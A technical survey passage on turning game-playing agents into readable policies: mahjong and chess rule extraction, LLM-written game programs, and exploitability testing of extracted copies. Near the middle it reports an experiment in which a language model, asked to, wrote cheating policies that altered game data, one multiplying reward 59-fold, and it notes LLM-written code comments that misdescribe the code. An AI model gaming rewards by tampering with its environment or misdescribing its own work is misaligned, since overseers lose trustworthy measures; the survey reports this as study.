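$$\text{value}(G) = 100 \times \Big(\sum_{f} \theta_f\Big) \times \prod_{m} \frac{u_m}{U}\,(h_m + k_m)$$

where $\theta_f$ is the player's preference for scoring pattern $f$, and the product covers every missing tile $m$. $U$ is the number of tiles the player can't see, and $u_m$ is how many of them are copies of $m$. The factor $h_m$ adjusts the chance of drawing the tile for the stage of the game and the neighbouring tiles still unseen. The number $k_m$ is 3 if the player could claim the tile from any opponent, 1 if only from the player on the left, and 0 if from nobody.

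Suppose two copies of a tile remain among 100 unseen tiles and $h_m$ is 1. The tile contributes a factor of 0.08 if the player can claim it from anyone, but only 0.02 if the player has to draw it. A goal's value therefore falls quickly toward zero as the number of missing tiles grows.

The procedure has 126 weights: 80 for scoring patterns, 34 for tiles and 12 for the adjustment $h_m$. Li and colleagues rewrote the second and third steps as an equivalent small neural network, used gradient methods to fit its weights to an agent's recorded actions, and put the fitted weights back into the readable procedure. In 10,000 test situations with random weights, the two versions gave identical results.

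Here is how the copy explains one opening discard by a strong mahjong program. These are four of the 64 goals it found, with values from the preprint:

| Goal | Value | Tiles it does not need |
|---|---|---|
| Lesser Honors and Knitted Tiles | 1.000 | 7 of dots, 9 of characters, 6, 8 and 9 of bamboos |
| Knitted Straight | 0.125 | 9 of characters, 9 of bamboos, north wind, red and white dragons |
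| Pure Straight | 0.018 | 2 of dots, 3 and 6 of characters, north wind, red and white dragons |
| Seven Pairs | 0.017 | 6, 8 and 9 of bamboos, north wind, red and white dragons |

Three of the four goals do not require the 9 of bamboos, so its total is 1.142. The total is 1.125 for the 9 of characters and 0.160 for each dragon. Over all 64 goals, the 9 of bamboos has the highest total by a wide margin, and the program did discard it. A mahjong player can check every step of this explanation, including whether the program was aiming for the first pattern.

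### How well the mahjong copy matches its targets

Li and colleagues copied three mahjong players: a simple program that only collects seven pairs, the strongest program on the Botzone platform, and a human with about 34,000 recorded games. The player's actual action was among the copy's top three choices in 97.2%, 93.5% and 90.1% of cases, respectively. These figures cover only situations with a real choice, which make up less than 30% of the total.

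Top-three accuracy is more lenient than agreement as other studies measure it. The preprint has both figures for copies of the Botzone program:

| Copy | First choice matches | Among the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Search procedure, 126 weights | 72.0% | 92.8% |
| Forest of 100 decision trees | 28.9% | 34.8% |
| Neural network, 34 million weights | 75.3% | 95.7% |

The search procedure performs nearly as well as a network with about 270,000 times as many weights. Even the network misses a quarter of the program's choices, partly because the order in which a player discards several useless tiles often doesn't matter.

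The forest's poor result doesn't prove that trees are unsuitable for mahjong, because the search procedure starts with the scoring rules and a list of nearby goals. If the forest received only the raw game situation, the comparison mainly measures the value of that built-in knowledge. A fairer test would give a tree the 64 goals as inputs.

The simple program's strategy is known, so it can be used to check the method. Li and colleagues scaled the pattern weights to total 100 and found a weight of 56.2 for Seven Pairs and 7.4 for the next pattern. The fitted tile weights also matched the program's fixed discarding order for all but three of the 34 tiles.

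For the other two players, the Botzone program and the human, the paper compares the weights with the patterns in their winning hands. Eight major patterns differed in frequency between the two by at least one percentage point, and in seven of them the player who used the pattern more also had the higher weight. The human, for example, won much more often with the Melded Hand pattern. Such comparisons work only between players, because a high weight for one player may mean either that the player likes the pattern or that it is easy to complete.

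Li and colleagues then multiplied the copy's weight for the All Types pattern by ten. The pattern's share of winning hands rose from 2.6% to 5.8%, while no other major pattern's share changed by more than one percentage point. So the weight controls how much the copy favors All Types, as its name suggests. The experiment doesn't show that the original program contains anything similar.

The fixed procedure also limits what the copy can explain. It accounts for which tiles are still unseen, but not for what opponents' discards reveal about their hands, which is an important part of the game. When someone wins on a discard with a hand worth 20 points, the player who discarded the tile pays 28 and the other two pay 8 each, so good players sometimes hold back a dangerous tile. The copy has no term for danger and can only explain such a move as the pursuit of some goal. Li and colleagues acknowledge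 that it may miss deceptive play and other strategies outside its template. They don't report how often the copy wins against the program it imitates, so their results better support using it to explain that program than to replace it.

### Logic rules from beginners' chess games

Chess players have names for many useful patterns, such as a fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once. Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, learn rules of this kind. Each rule has variables for the position, the square a piece leaves and the square it moves to. For a fork, the conditions are roughly that the piece, once moved, attacks opposing pieces on two different squares. The same rule applies to knights, queens and pawns anywhere on the board, so it isn't a problem that the legal moves change from one position to the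 next.

The researchers wrote the fork rule from the chess literature as an illustration, and the program did not learn it. The rule also shows how much a readable rule can omit, because it does not check whether the opponent can capture the forking piece.

The learning method is inductive logic programming. The user supplies a vocabulary of conditions, such as "attacks", along with examples of moves that the target player did and didn't make. The program searches for combinations of conditions that fit as many of the player's moves and as few of the other moves as possible. Krishnan and colleagues modified an existing system, Popper, so that its rules produce only legal moves, and discarded rules that never apply or that account for too few of the examples.

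Most rules of this kind apply only in some positions, so they form a partial policy. Krishnan and colleagues evaluate them with two measures besides accuracy. Coverage is the share of positions in which a rule $\sigma$ suggests a move:

$$\text{coverage}(\sigma, P) = \frac{|P_A|}{|P|}$$

where $P$ is the set of test positions and $P_A$ the subset in which the rule applies. Divergence is the average distance between the suggested moves and the move the player made:

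$$\text{divergence}(\sigma, P) = \frac{1}{|P_A|}\sum_{(s,\,a_1) \in P_A}\;\sum_{a_2} \sigma(a_2|s)\, d(s, a_1, a_2)$$

Here $a_1$ is the player's move in position $s$, $\sigma(a_2|s)$ is the probability the rule assigns to the move $a_2$, and a chess engine supplies the distance $d$. If a rule applies in 20 of 100 positions, its coverage is 0.2. If in one of those positions the rule suggests two moves with equal probability, one identical to the player's and one at a distance of 1, that position contributes 0.5.

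A low divergence can be hard to interpret. If the distance is based on the engine's evaluation of each move, two different moves with equal evaluations have a distance of zero, so a rule could score well without ever predicting the player's move.

The training data were 1,297 positions from online games between beginners, each with the move played, and the test set had 100 more. The learned rules imitated the beginners better than random moves did, as measured with the engine Stockfish 14. Random moves are a weak baseline, since even a beginner's moves are far from random. The test set is also small for evaluating partial rules, since a rule with 5% coverage would apply in only five of the test positions.

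The targets were human players, so the study doesn't show whether the method can describe a trained chess network, although the method could use a network's moves as examples. Krishnan and colleagues justify the format by the role of tactics in chess teaching, but they didn't have players read the rules, and they leave measuring whether the rules improve play to future work.

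## Having language models write the policy as a program

The mahjong procedure and the chess rules both needed people who knew the game to write down its useful concepts in advance. Language models can write such concepts as code, including the memory, loops and comparisons between units that small decision trees lack. Researchers use these models either to write a program that imitates an existing agent or to write a readable program that plays well without an expert to copy.

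### Program search guided by a trained network

Imitating an agent with a program is an older idea than having language models write it. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, searched for programs that could drive a car in TORCS, a racing simulator. Their method has six steps:

1. Train a neural network to drive and record one lap.
2. Write a sketch, a grammar that restricts the form of the program.
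3. Generate programs that imitate the recorded actions, test them on the track, and start with the one that earns the most reward.
4. Let the current program drive a lap, and label the situations it reaches with the network's actions, as in DAgger.
5. Among programs with a similar structure, pick the one whose actions are closest to the network's.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the reward stops improving.

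The sketch for TORCS allowed only programs that switch between PID controllers. A PID controller is a standard engineering device that corrects an error according to its current size, its recent total and its rate of change. In one of the programs, the accelerator setting is

$$3.97\,e_t + 0.01\sum_{k=0}^{4} e_{t-k} + 48.79\,(e_t - e_{t-1})$$

where $e_t$ is the target engine speed minus the actual speed. The target is 0.44 if the car is almost exactly on the centre line and 0.40 otherwise. If the car is on the line and the engine speed is steady at 0.34, the setting is about 0.40. If the speed has just risen from 0.33 to 0.34, the setting is about −0.09, so the car eases off before it reaches the target. The program uses only two of the 29 available sensors.

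Verma and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. These are the average lap times:

| Driver | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0:54 | 1:50 |
| Program, full method | 1:02 | 2:39 |
| Program without if-statements | 1:02 | 2:45 |
| Program found without the network | 2:07 | none within 12 hours |
| Program found without step 4 | none within 12 hours | none within 12 hours |
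| Program found without the sketch | none within 12 hours | none within 12 hours |

The network's guidance and the sketch were both essential on the harder track. The sketch came from people who already knew that PID controllers can drive a car.

However, the program does not explain the network well. It is 45% slower on Aalborg, and its steering varies only about a quarter as much. Verma and colleagues used reward to choose the starting program and decide when to stop, and they don't report how often the program and the network agree.

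The programs also finished four tracks they had never driven on, while the networks crashed on all four. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs succeeded because they drove more slowly. They trained new networks with half the weight on forward speed in the reward. Only 13 of 30 networks learned to finish the easier training track and 4 of 15 the harder one, but between 69% and 100% of those that did also finished each unseen track. The programs' advantage on new tracks therefore seems to have come largely from cautious driving, which a network can also learn.

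A later method, PROPEL, keeps the network close to what a program can express. Saulières describes two versions, one that searches for programs and one that fits trees much as VIPER does. The constraint makes the network easier to copy, but it doesn't help someone who wants to explain an existing network.

### Language models that write imitations

Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, had a language model write the imitation directly. Their method, ROTE, shows the model a short record of an agent's behaviour, often about 20 steps, and asks for many short Python programs that could explain it. It then weights each program $\lambda$ by how well it fits the record:

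$$p(\lambda \mid \text{record}) \;\propto\; p(\lambda)\prod_{t} p(a_t \mid o_t, \lambda)$$

Here $p(\lambda)$ is the program's weight before any comparison with the record. The factor for each step is $1-\epsilon$ if the program predicts the action the agent took, and $\epsilon$ divided by the number of other actions if it doesn't. With six actions and $\epsilon = 0.1$, these factors are 0.9 and 0.02, so a program that predicts 18 of 20 actions gets about 2,000 times the weight of one that predicts 16, if both have the same $p(\lambda)$. The final prediction combines the best programs according to their weights.

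Jha and colleagues tested ROTE on agents that followed ten hand-written scripts in a grid world, on people who acted out the same scripts, and on language-model agents doing simulated housework. ROTE predicted the next action better than a neural network trained to imitate the agents, even though it used DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a small model from 2024. In the grid world it did about as well as human observers overall, though the observers were better at anticipating some behaviours, such as a clockwise patrol.

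The scripted agents were short programs, so a short program could describe them exactly, but a network trained on a complex game may have no such description. Jha and colleagues also prompt the language model to assume that the agent moves between a few internal states by fixed rules. When they enforced that structure more strictly, predictions of the housework agents' behavior became significantly worse.

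A language model may write down the textbook strategy it learned for a famous game instead of reproducing an agent's mistakes. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) reproduces mistakes, though in grid puzzles rather than games, by having a language model edit a correct program until it produces a wrong answer that a person or another model gave. But many faulty programs can produce the same wrong answer, so a match on one puzzle is weak evidence of how the person or model reached it.

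In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026), a language model writes programs that model how people and language models play repeated rock-paper-scissors, a two-player game. Each program has at most ten adjustable numbers, which the researchers fit to data. As of December 2026, no published work appears to have used a language model to write a program that imitates a network trained by reinforcement learning in a complex multi-agent game.

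### Code-Space Response Oracles

More of the recent work has language models write strong policies from scratch. In a game with opponents, this raises the question of whom the program should be able to beat. Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, a Google DeepMind paper from March 2026, let the set of opponents grow:

1. Start with one simple program.
2. Play all the programs found so far against one another and record the results in a table.
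3. Compute an equilibrium of this table, which gives the probability of using each program.
4. Give a language model the rules of the game and either the code or a summary of the programs in that mixture. Ask it for a best response, meaning a program that earns as much as possible against the mixture.
5. Test the new program, revise it if necessary, add it to the set, and return to step 2.

Suppose the game is a single throw of rock-paper-scissors and the first program always plays rock. The best response is a program that always plays paper. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium of these two programs uses only the paper program, and the best response to that equilibrium is a program that always plays scissors. With all three programs in the set, the equilibrium uses each a third of the time, and no new program can beat it on average.

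An older method, Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO), uses the same loop but trains a neural network in step 4. Here, a language model writes a program in that step instead, so every policy in the set is code. The final strategy is still a mixture of policies, so a reader may have to study several programs to understand it.

Hennes and colleagues compared three ways of writing the new program. In the simplest, the language model answers a single prompt. In the second, iterative refinement, it rewrites a losing program up to ten times, keeps changes that raise the score, and stops once the program at least breaks even. The third uses AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly edits many programs in parallel and builds on the ones that score best. All the experiments used Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) and ran for 20 rounds.

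### Scores in rock-paper-scissors and small-scale poker

The first test was repeated rock-paper-scissors with 1,000 throws per match. Random play breaks even on average against any opponent, so it can't exploit a predictable one. The opponents were 43 hand-written programs, mostly from international competitions. The table gives the average return against them, the average loss to the toughest opponent, and the first number minus the second.

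| Player | Average return | Worst loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, with summaries of opponents | 130.2 | 66.7 | 63.5 |
| Iterative refinement, with code of five opponents | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |
| AlphaEvolve, with summaries of opponents | 50.5 | 25.2 | 25.4 |
| PSRO with neural networks | −108.9 | 423.2 | −532.1 |
| Language model asked for a prediction at every throw | 193.2 | 67.2 | 126.0 |

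Leaving information about the opponents out of the single prompt made a large difference, raising the worst loss to 614. Iterative refinement came close to the language model in the last row, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. That model needs 1,000 calls per match, while the finished programs need no model calls.

Beating these neural networks doesn't show that programs can compete with well-trained ones. The networks did much worse than a player that chooses at random, which would score about zero in every column.

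The second game was Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards, two betting rounds and one shared card. Each match had 100 hands. The only test opponents were one that always calls, one that folds whenever it can, and an equilibrium strategy from CFR+, a variant of counterfactual regret minimisation.

| Player | Average return | Against "always call" | Against "always fold" | Against equilibrium |
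|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 40.4 | 99.7 | 41.0 | −19.6 |
| Iterative refinement | 43.8 | 83.8 | 57.3 | −9.8 |
| AlphaEvolve | 49.3 | 110.3 | 42.0 | −4.4 |
| PSRO with neural networks | 13.3 | 57.7 | 40.7 | −58.4 |
| Equilibrium strategy | 39.8 | 62.1 | 57.4 | 0.0 |

AlphaEvolve has the best average here, but its lead over the equilibrium strategy comes entirely from one very weak opponent. It loses little to the equilibrium player, which is a good sign, but that player never adapts, so an opponent designed to exploit the programs might win much more.

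### Long code and its comments

Hennes and colleagues describe their policies as fully interpretable because the policies are commented source code. The two programs they print are long, with about 341 lines for rock-paper-scissors and 409 for poker, so it is unclear how much a reader would understand from them.

The rock-paper-scissors program contains 32 predictors that each predict the opponent's next move. For example, one predicts that the opponent will repeat its last move, and others predict what has usually followed the last few moves. After every throw, the program multiplies each predictor's score by 0.985 and adds 1 if its prediction was right. Each predictor's vote is weighted by the fifth power of its score, so a predictor with twice another's score gets 32 times the weight. The program then plays the move that beats the prediction with the highest total weight.

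This general plan is easy to understand, but nobody could work out an action by hand during a match, because each action depends on 32 scores and on counts from all the previous throws. With a deep decision tree, a person can work out each action by hand but would struggle to understand the general plan.

The comments are not a reliable guide to the code. One predictor is meant to work out how the opponent is predicting the program's moves. The opening comment calls it the "most critical", and Hennes and colleagues call it the most advanced component. But its vote follows the same formula as the votes of the other 31, and it contains a bug. In one of the five cases it handles, the program stores its records under a plain move, such as "rock", but looks them up under a list containing that move, so it finds nothing and the predictor makes no guess.

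The mismatch in the poker program is larger. Its opening comment describes a strategy built around a single "bravery" parameter that adapts to the opponent, but the code has no such parameter. The language model was prompted to edit this program a few lines at a time, so the comment probably describes an earlier version.

The program actually estimates the average profit from each action and takes the highest. For a raise, it uses

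$$p_{\text{fold}} \times \text{pot} \;+\; (1 - p_{\text{fold}}) \times (q \times \text{larger pot} - \text{cost of raising})$$

where $p_{\text{fold}}$ is how often the opponent has folded to such a raise and $q$ is the estimated chance of winning a showdown. Suppose the pot is 4, there is no bet to match, a raise costs 2, and the program has a weak hand with $q = 0.2$. Checking is worth 0.8. If the opponent folds half the time, raising is worth $2 + 0.5 \times (0.2 \times 8 - 2) = 1.8$, so the program bluffs. If the opponent never folds, raising is worth −0.4, so it checks.

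A reader who knows the formula can predict how the program will treat different opponents, which most extracted trees don't make possible. The code also shows that the program never chooses at random, so an opponent who had the code and remembered the earlier hands could work out which cards would lead it to raise. This weakness isn't apparent from the comment, which describes the strategy as difficult for learning opponents to model. Reviewers of such programs should probably delete the comments first and write a new description from the code.

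### Programs that have to cooperate

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had language models write programs for two sequential social dilemmas, games in which selfish behaviour hurts the group over time. In Gathering, agents collect apples and can temporarily remove rivals from the game. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and an agent loses a point each time it uses the cleaning beam. All ten agents run the same program.

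The language model writes a first program, receives feedback on how it did, and revises it three times. With scalar feedback, it learns only the average reward per agent. With denser feedback, it also receives measures of the group's efficiency, how equally the agents share the rewards, how long resources last, and how peaceful the game is. In both cases, the prompt asks only for more reward. Gallego used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both from early 2026. The table gives the whole team's reward per step:

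| Game and model | First program | After scalar feedback | After denser feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering, Claude | 1.85 | 3.47 | 3.53 |
| Gathering, Gemini | 3.71 | 4.58 | 4.59 |
| Cleanup, Claude | −1.01 | 1.14 | 1.37 |
| Cleanup, Gemini | 0.45 | 1.79 | 2.75 |

Denser feedback made almost no difference to the reward in Gathering but helped in Cleanup. Gallego's explanation is that opposite mistakes can produce the same reward. Suppose a team earns 1,800 points with two cleaners, 2,700 with four and 1,800 with seven. A score of 1,800 doesn't show whether to add or remove cleaners, but the other measures do, because apples run out early when too few agents clean and rewards become unequal when too many do.

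The printed programs fit this explanation. With scalar feedback, one program let only four particular agents clean, each only when pollution exceeded a fixed level. With denser feedback, another program sent more agents to clean as pollution rose and moved them to positions where one shot removed the most waste. The size of the gain is uncertain, however, because each average comes from only three independent runs, and Gemini's results in Cleanup ranged from 1.16 to 2.57 with scalar feedback and from 1.44 to 3.49 with denser feedback.

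These programs also have an easier coordination problem than the StarCraft agents. Each one receives the full state of the game, including everyone's position, and its teammates run the same code. In Gathering, this means every agent can compute the same division of the map and collect only the apples it can reach first. The learning baseline used a table of Q-values rather than a deep network, so the results don't show how the programs compare with modern multi-agent training.

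Giving programs access to the game's internal data also creates a way to cheat. When Gallego asked Claude Opus 4.6 for programs that exploit this access, it wrote five. One made apples appear at every step and raised its agent's reward 59-fold. It also gave the group higher efficiency than any program that didn't cheat, so it would have looked excellent if judged by the social measures alone. Gallego found no such cheating in the ordinary experiments. Readable code makes this kind of cheating easier to catch, since a reviewer can look for lines that change the game's data.

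*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used code to help partners coordinate. A language model (OpenAI's o4-mini) reads one agent's program and writes the other's to suit it, then the roles switch. The agents quickly found the best joint action in three small games with three actions each. In a foraging game on a grid, where both agents have to pick up each item together, results fluctuated widely and got worse towards the end of training.

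### Copying or writing afresh

If the goal is to replace a network, writing a new program has a practical advantage over copying the network into a readable form. The new program only has to express some good strategy, which may be much simpler than the network's, while a copy is limited by both the network's skill and how well the readable form can express what the network does. Gumin, Liu and colleagues (2026) make this argument against what they call "decompiling" networks in *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search*.

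They searched for programs in 14 games, most of them about chasing, avoiding or collecting things, plus dodgeball and football. Each method had 20 minutes per game:

| Method | Average score, relative to exhaustive search | Programs tested per game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 as a coding agent | 0.76 | about 540 |
| Exhaustive search through short programs | 1.00 | about 2 million |
| Both: GPT-5.5 writes the outline, search fills the gaps | 1.23 | about 171,000 |

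The plain search ran on a laptop and still beat the language model. In one game, it found that a mouse should press a button repeatedly until the map is full of cheese before collecting any. GPT-5.5 alone missed this strategy. The combined method also beat networks trained with PPO in 10 of the 14 games and tied in football. However, Gumin and colleagues scored each policy by its worst result over several random starts, which favours the programs because only they were selected by that measure.

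One of the network's three wins shows why a new program can't explain an existing network. In the game ButtonCats, the network and the program both learned to circle a button and press it repeatedly. The network scored 157 and the program 24, because the programming language didn't allow the program to press as rapidly. Someone who read the program to understand the network would get the general idea right but miss the rapid pressing, which was the main reason for the network's score.

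The evidence for writing programs from scratch is strongest in single-player games. *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (2025) reports Python programs for Atari games that are competitive with deep reinforcement learning. *AutoHarness* (2026) produces complete policies for 16 single-player text games but leaves out two-player games, because a good policy for those often has to reason about the opponent and search ahead during play. GPT-6 Astra's StarCraft II programs won hard team battles, but only against a scripted opponent.

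An engineer who only needs a readable policy should therefore try writing one before copying a network, especially if the game has a fast simulator and clear rules. Finding out why a network already in use fails requires a readable copy of that network. Language models could help write the copy too. AlphaEvolve improves programs according to whatever score it receives, so researchers could score a program on its agreement with the trained network instead of on reward, and measure that agreement partly in situations the program reaches in its own games.

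## Testing the copy against opponents it has not met

Most scores reported so far come from games against one kind of opponent, usually a fixed script or the networks that trained alongside the expert. Such a score averages over the situations that opponent creates. A different opponent creates different situations, and one that is trying to win will look for those the copy handles badly.

### A rare mistake

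Suppose a copy plays exactly like its expert except in one situation, where it picks an action that scores one point less. The situation comes up in 2% of ordinary games, so the copy's measured loss is 0.02 points per game. If each game has 25 decisions, the copy still agrees with the expert on 99.92% of them. A test of 100 ordinary games has a 13% chance of never reaching the situation.

If an opponent can force the situation in every game, the copy loses a full point per game, 50 times the measured loss, even though its rules are the same. The 2% came from opponents that had no reason to seek out this situation, because the expert handles it well, so it is not an estimate of how often an opponent could reach it on purpose.

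### Exploitability

Exploitability measures the damage that the most harmful opponent can do. In a two-player zero-sum game,

$$\text{exploitability}(\hat\pi) = v - \min_{\sigma} U(\hat\pi, \sigma)$$

where $v$ is the value of the game (the player's average score when both sides play optimally) and $U(\hat\pi, \sigma)$ is the copy's average score against an opponent that uses policy $\sigma$. The policy that minimises this score is a best response to the copy. If the game in the example has a value of 0 and the opponent can do nothing worse than force the bad situation, the copy's exploitability is 1.

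Rock-paper-scissors is an extreme case. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, so the value of the game is 0. A player who throws each shape a third of the time breaks even on average against everyone, and so has an exploitability of 0. A trained network probably won't match those proportions exactly. Suppose it throws rock 34% of the time and the other two shapes 33% each. The best response is to throw paper every time, which wins 34% of throws and loses 33%, so the network's exploitability is only 0.01.

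A tree that keeps only the network's most likely action always throws rock. An opponent that always throws paper beats it every time, so the tree's exploitability is 1. A test against an opponent that throws at random would show no difference between the tree and the network, because both average zero. The tree that always bluffed in the small poker game had the same flaw. Storing the network's probabilities in the leaf would make the tree as safe as the network.

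Games that are not zero-sum have no single value to compare with. For these, researchers use the Nash gap, which Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, define as

$$\text{NashGap}(\pi) = \max_i \big[V_i(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi)\big]$$

where $V_i$ is player $i$'s expected return and $\pi_i^*$ is a best response to the other players' policies. The gap is the most that any one player could gain by switching policy alone, and it is zero in a Nash equilibrium. In a cooperative game, it measures how much the team's score would rise if one member switched to the best policy for its current teammates.

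### A sequence of test opponents

Nobody can test a copy against every possible opponent. It makes sense to start with the tests that need the fewest resources and run the more demanding ones only if the copy passes.

| Test opponent | What a bad score reveals | What a good score leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original opponent | The copy fails even in familiar conditions | Whether the copy depends on this opponent's habits | Test games only |
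| Networks from other training runs | The copy, or the expert behind it, depends on those habits | Weaknesses that none of these networks happens to attack | One training run per opponent, unless saved networks exist |
| Other extracted policies | The copy mishandles clumsy or unusual play | How it does against strong play | Little, if the policies already exist |
| A network trained against the copy | A weakness, and a minimum for its size | Weaknesses that the training missed | A new training run for every copy |

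The last test is often easier to run than the training that produced the expert. The copy no longer changes, so a single opponent faces an ordinary single-agent learning problem, though an opposing team still has to learn to coordinate. In either case, training may not find the best response, so the result is a lower bound on exploitability. An exact calculation is possible only in small games. Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, measured exploitability for noughts and crosses but found an exact calculation intractable for Connect Four.

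An engineer who finds an opponent that beats the copy should also run it against the expert. If the expert loses too, the copy may have inherited the weakness, and the copy's rules may help explain it. If only the copy loses, the extraction probably introduced the weakness. When the copy is meant to explain the expert, these games are also a good place to measure agreement between the two, since they contain situations where the two are likely to differ.

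### MAVIPER's trees against five kinds of opponent

Milani and colleagues tested trees of depth 4 against five opponents in physical deception and predator-prey. The opponents used the expert networks or trees produced by MAVIPER, IVIPER, plain imitation or fitted Q-iteration, an older method that fits trees to estimated Q-values. The table gives the average over all five opponents, with the standard deviation across opponents in brackets for predator-prey.

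| Team and measure | MAVIPER | IVIPER | Plain imitation | Fitted Q-iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders, share of games with both targets covered | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Intruder, share of games in which it reached the real target | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Predators, catches per game (more is better) | 2.51 (0.72) | 1.98 (0.58) | 1.14 (0.28) | 0.26 (0.11) |
| Prey, catches per game (fewer is better) | 1.76 (0.80) | 2.16 (1.24) | 2.36 (1.89) | 2.40 (1.61) |

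MAVIPER's defenders have a clear lead, but changing the intruder barely tested them. Their success rate stayed between 76% and 79% against every intruder, presumably because an intruder can do little to stop two defenders from covering two targets. The expert defenders' results varied more. They covered both targets in 90% to 93% of games against four of the intruders, but in only 79% against the one from fitted Q-iteration, which was by far the weakest. That intruder may have moved in ways that never came up in the expert networks' training, in which case even an incompetent opponent can be a useful test.

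In predator-prey, the results depend heavily on the opponent. MAVIPER's predators made about two and a half times as many catches against IVIPER's prey as against the expert prey. They still did better than the other tree predators against every kind of prey.

MAVIPER's prey have the best average, but their lead over plain-imitation prey comes entirely from the games against expert predators, which caught the plain-imitation prey about twice as often as MAVIPER's. Against the other four kinds of predator, both averaged 1.50, so a test without expert predators would have shown no difference between the two methods. The worst result is more useful here than the average because adding weak opponents to the test doesn't improve it.

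None of these opponents had trained against the trees. In a separate experiment on physical deception, Milani and colleagues froze each team of trees and trained a new network team against it. MAVIPER's defenders were the least exploitable at all three tree depths (2, 4 and 6). Among the intruders, plain imitation did well. MAVIPER and IVIPER came second, and they are the same method here because the intruder is a team of one.

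Milani and colleagues measure exploitability as the new opponent's score minus the original opponent's score, rather than comparing the new opponent's score with the value of the game. Their measure can therefore miss a weakness that the original opponent already exploits. If a copy always throws rock and its original opponent always throws paper, no new opponent can do better, so the measure would be zero. They ran this experiment only in physical deception, so they did not test the predators and prey against opponents trained to beat them.

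### Why matching the expert's return is not enough

*Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) is a theoretical study of the problem in which a mediator, such as a navigation app, recommends an action to each agent. An agent may ignore the recommendation if it can do better by acting differently. The learner tries to copy an expert mediator from examples of its recommendations.

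The copy can be compared with the expert in two ways. The value gap is the largest drop in any agent's payoff when everyone follows the copy instead of the expert. Regret is the most any agent could gain by deviating while the others keep following the recommendations, and the regret gap is the copy's regret minus the expert's. A performance test against the original opponent is closer to measuring the value gap, because nobody in the test tries to exploit the copy.

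To see how the two are related, write $J_i(\hat\pi)$ for agent $i$'s return when everyone follows the copy and $J_i(\hat\pi, \phi)$ for its return when it deviates according to some plan $\phi$. With $\pi^*$ for the expert, the agent's gain from deviating is

$$J_i(\hat\pi, \phi) - J_i(\hat\pi) = \big[J_i(\hat\pi, \phi) - J_i(\pi^*, \phi)\big] + \big[J_i(\pi^*, \phi) - J_i(\pi^*)\big] + \big[J_i(\pi^*) - J_i(\hat\pi)\big]$$

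In the example of the rare mistake, let agent $i$ be the opponent and let $\phi$ be the plan to force the bad situation. Suppose the opponent earns nothing from the expert, whether or not it forces the situation. The first bracket is then 1 − 0 = 1, the second is 0 and the third is 0 − 0.02 = −0.02, so the opponent gains 0.98 by deviating. Ordinary test games measure only the third bracket, but the opponent's gain comes from the first, which depends on how the copy and the expert each respond after the opponent deviates.

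If the bad situation never comes up in the expert's games, the third bracket is zero, but the first can still be large. Tang and colleagues prove this with a game in which the first agent can change its opening action and lead all the agents to a state the expert never visits. The copy matches the expert in every state the expert visits, so the two earn identical returns, but the copy may recommend anything in the unvisited state. Its regret gap can therefore grow in proportion to the length of the game. This cannot happen in a single-agent game, because no other agent can steer a perfect copy away from the expert's path.

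Bergerault and colleagues show that a copy which matches the expert's actions exactly is safe if the expert is in equilibrium and visits every state. Matching only how often the expert visits each state is not enough. In a two-player cooperative game they construct, the expert and the copy both spend a third of their time in each of three states, but the copy gets the worst reward at every step.

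They also asked whether a measured imitation error can be turned into a guarantee. It can if each player's expert policy is dominant, meaning it is the best policy whatever the others do. The Nash gap is then at most

$$\frac{2n\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

for $n$ players, where $\epsilon$ is the average difference between a player's action probabilities and its expert's, summed over the actions, for the player with the largest error. With two players and $\gamma = 0.95$, this comes to $1{,}600\,\epsilon$. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, no Nash gap can exceed 40, so the bound is informative only when $\epsilon$ is below 0.025. For policies that never choose at random, that means an agreement above 98.75%, far more than the roughly 77% to 79% of the StarCraft II copies on the eight-marine map. Dominance is also rare where coordination matters. In physical deception, a defender's best target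 depends on where its teammate goes.

Without dominance, the calculation becomes much harder. Bergerault and colleagues prove that even finding the smallest Nash gap compatible with a given imitation error is PPAD-hard, which means it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary two-player game. Nobody knows a method for doing that which is always fast. The proof covers games that need not be zero-sum and holds even when the rules and rewards are fully known. In most games, then, an engineer can't work out from a copy's agreement score how exploitable it is, and has to test it.

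### What the training data would have to contain

Tang and colleagues propose two remedies. One is expert data that cover every state, and the other is an expert that can be asked what it would do in any state. Full coverage is a lot to ask of recorded games. Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, showed that for two-player zero-sum games the data only need to cover the states that matter to a best-responding opponent. Their guarantee for plain imitation depends on the ratio

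$$C = \max_s \frac{\text{how often } s \text{ comes up when the expert faces a best response to the copy}}{\text{how often } s \text{ comes up in the expert's recorded games}}$$

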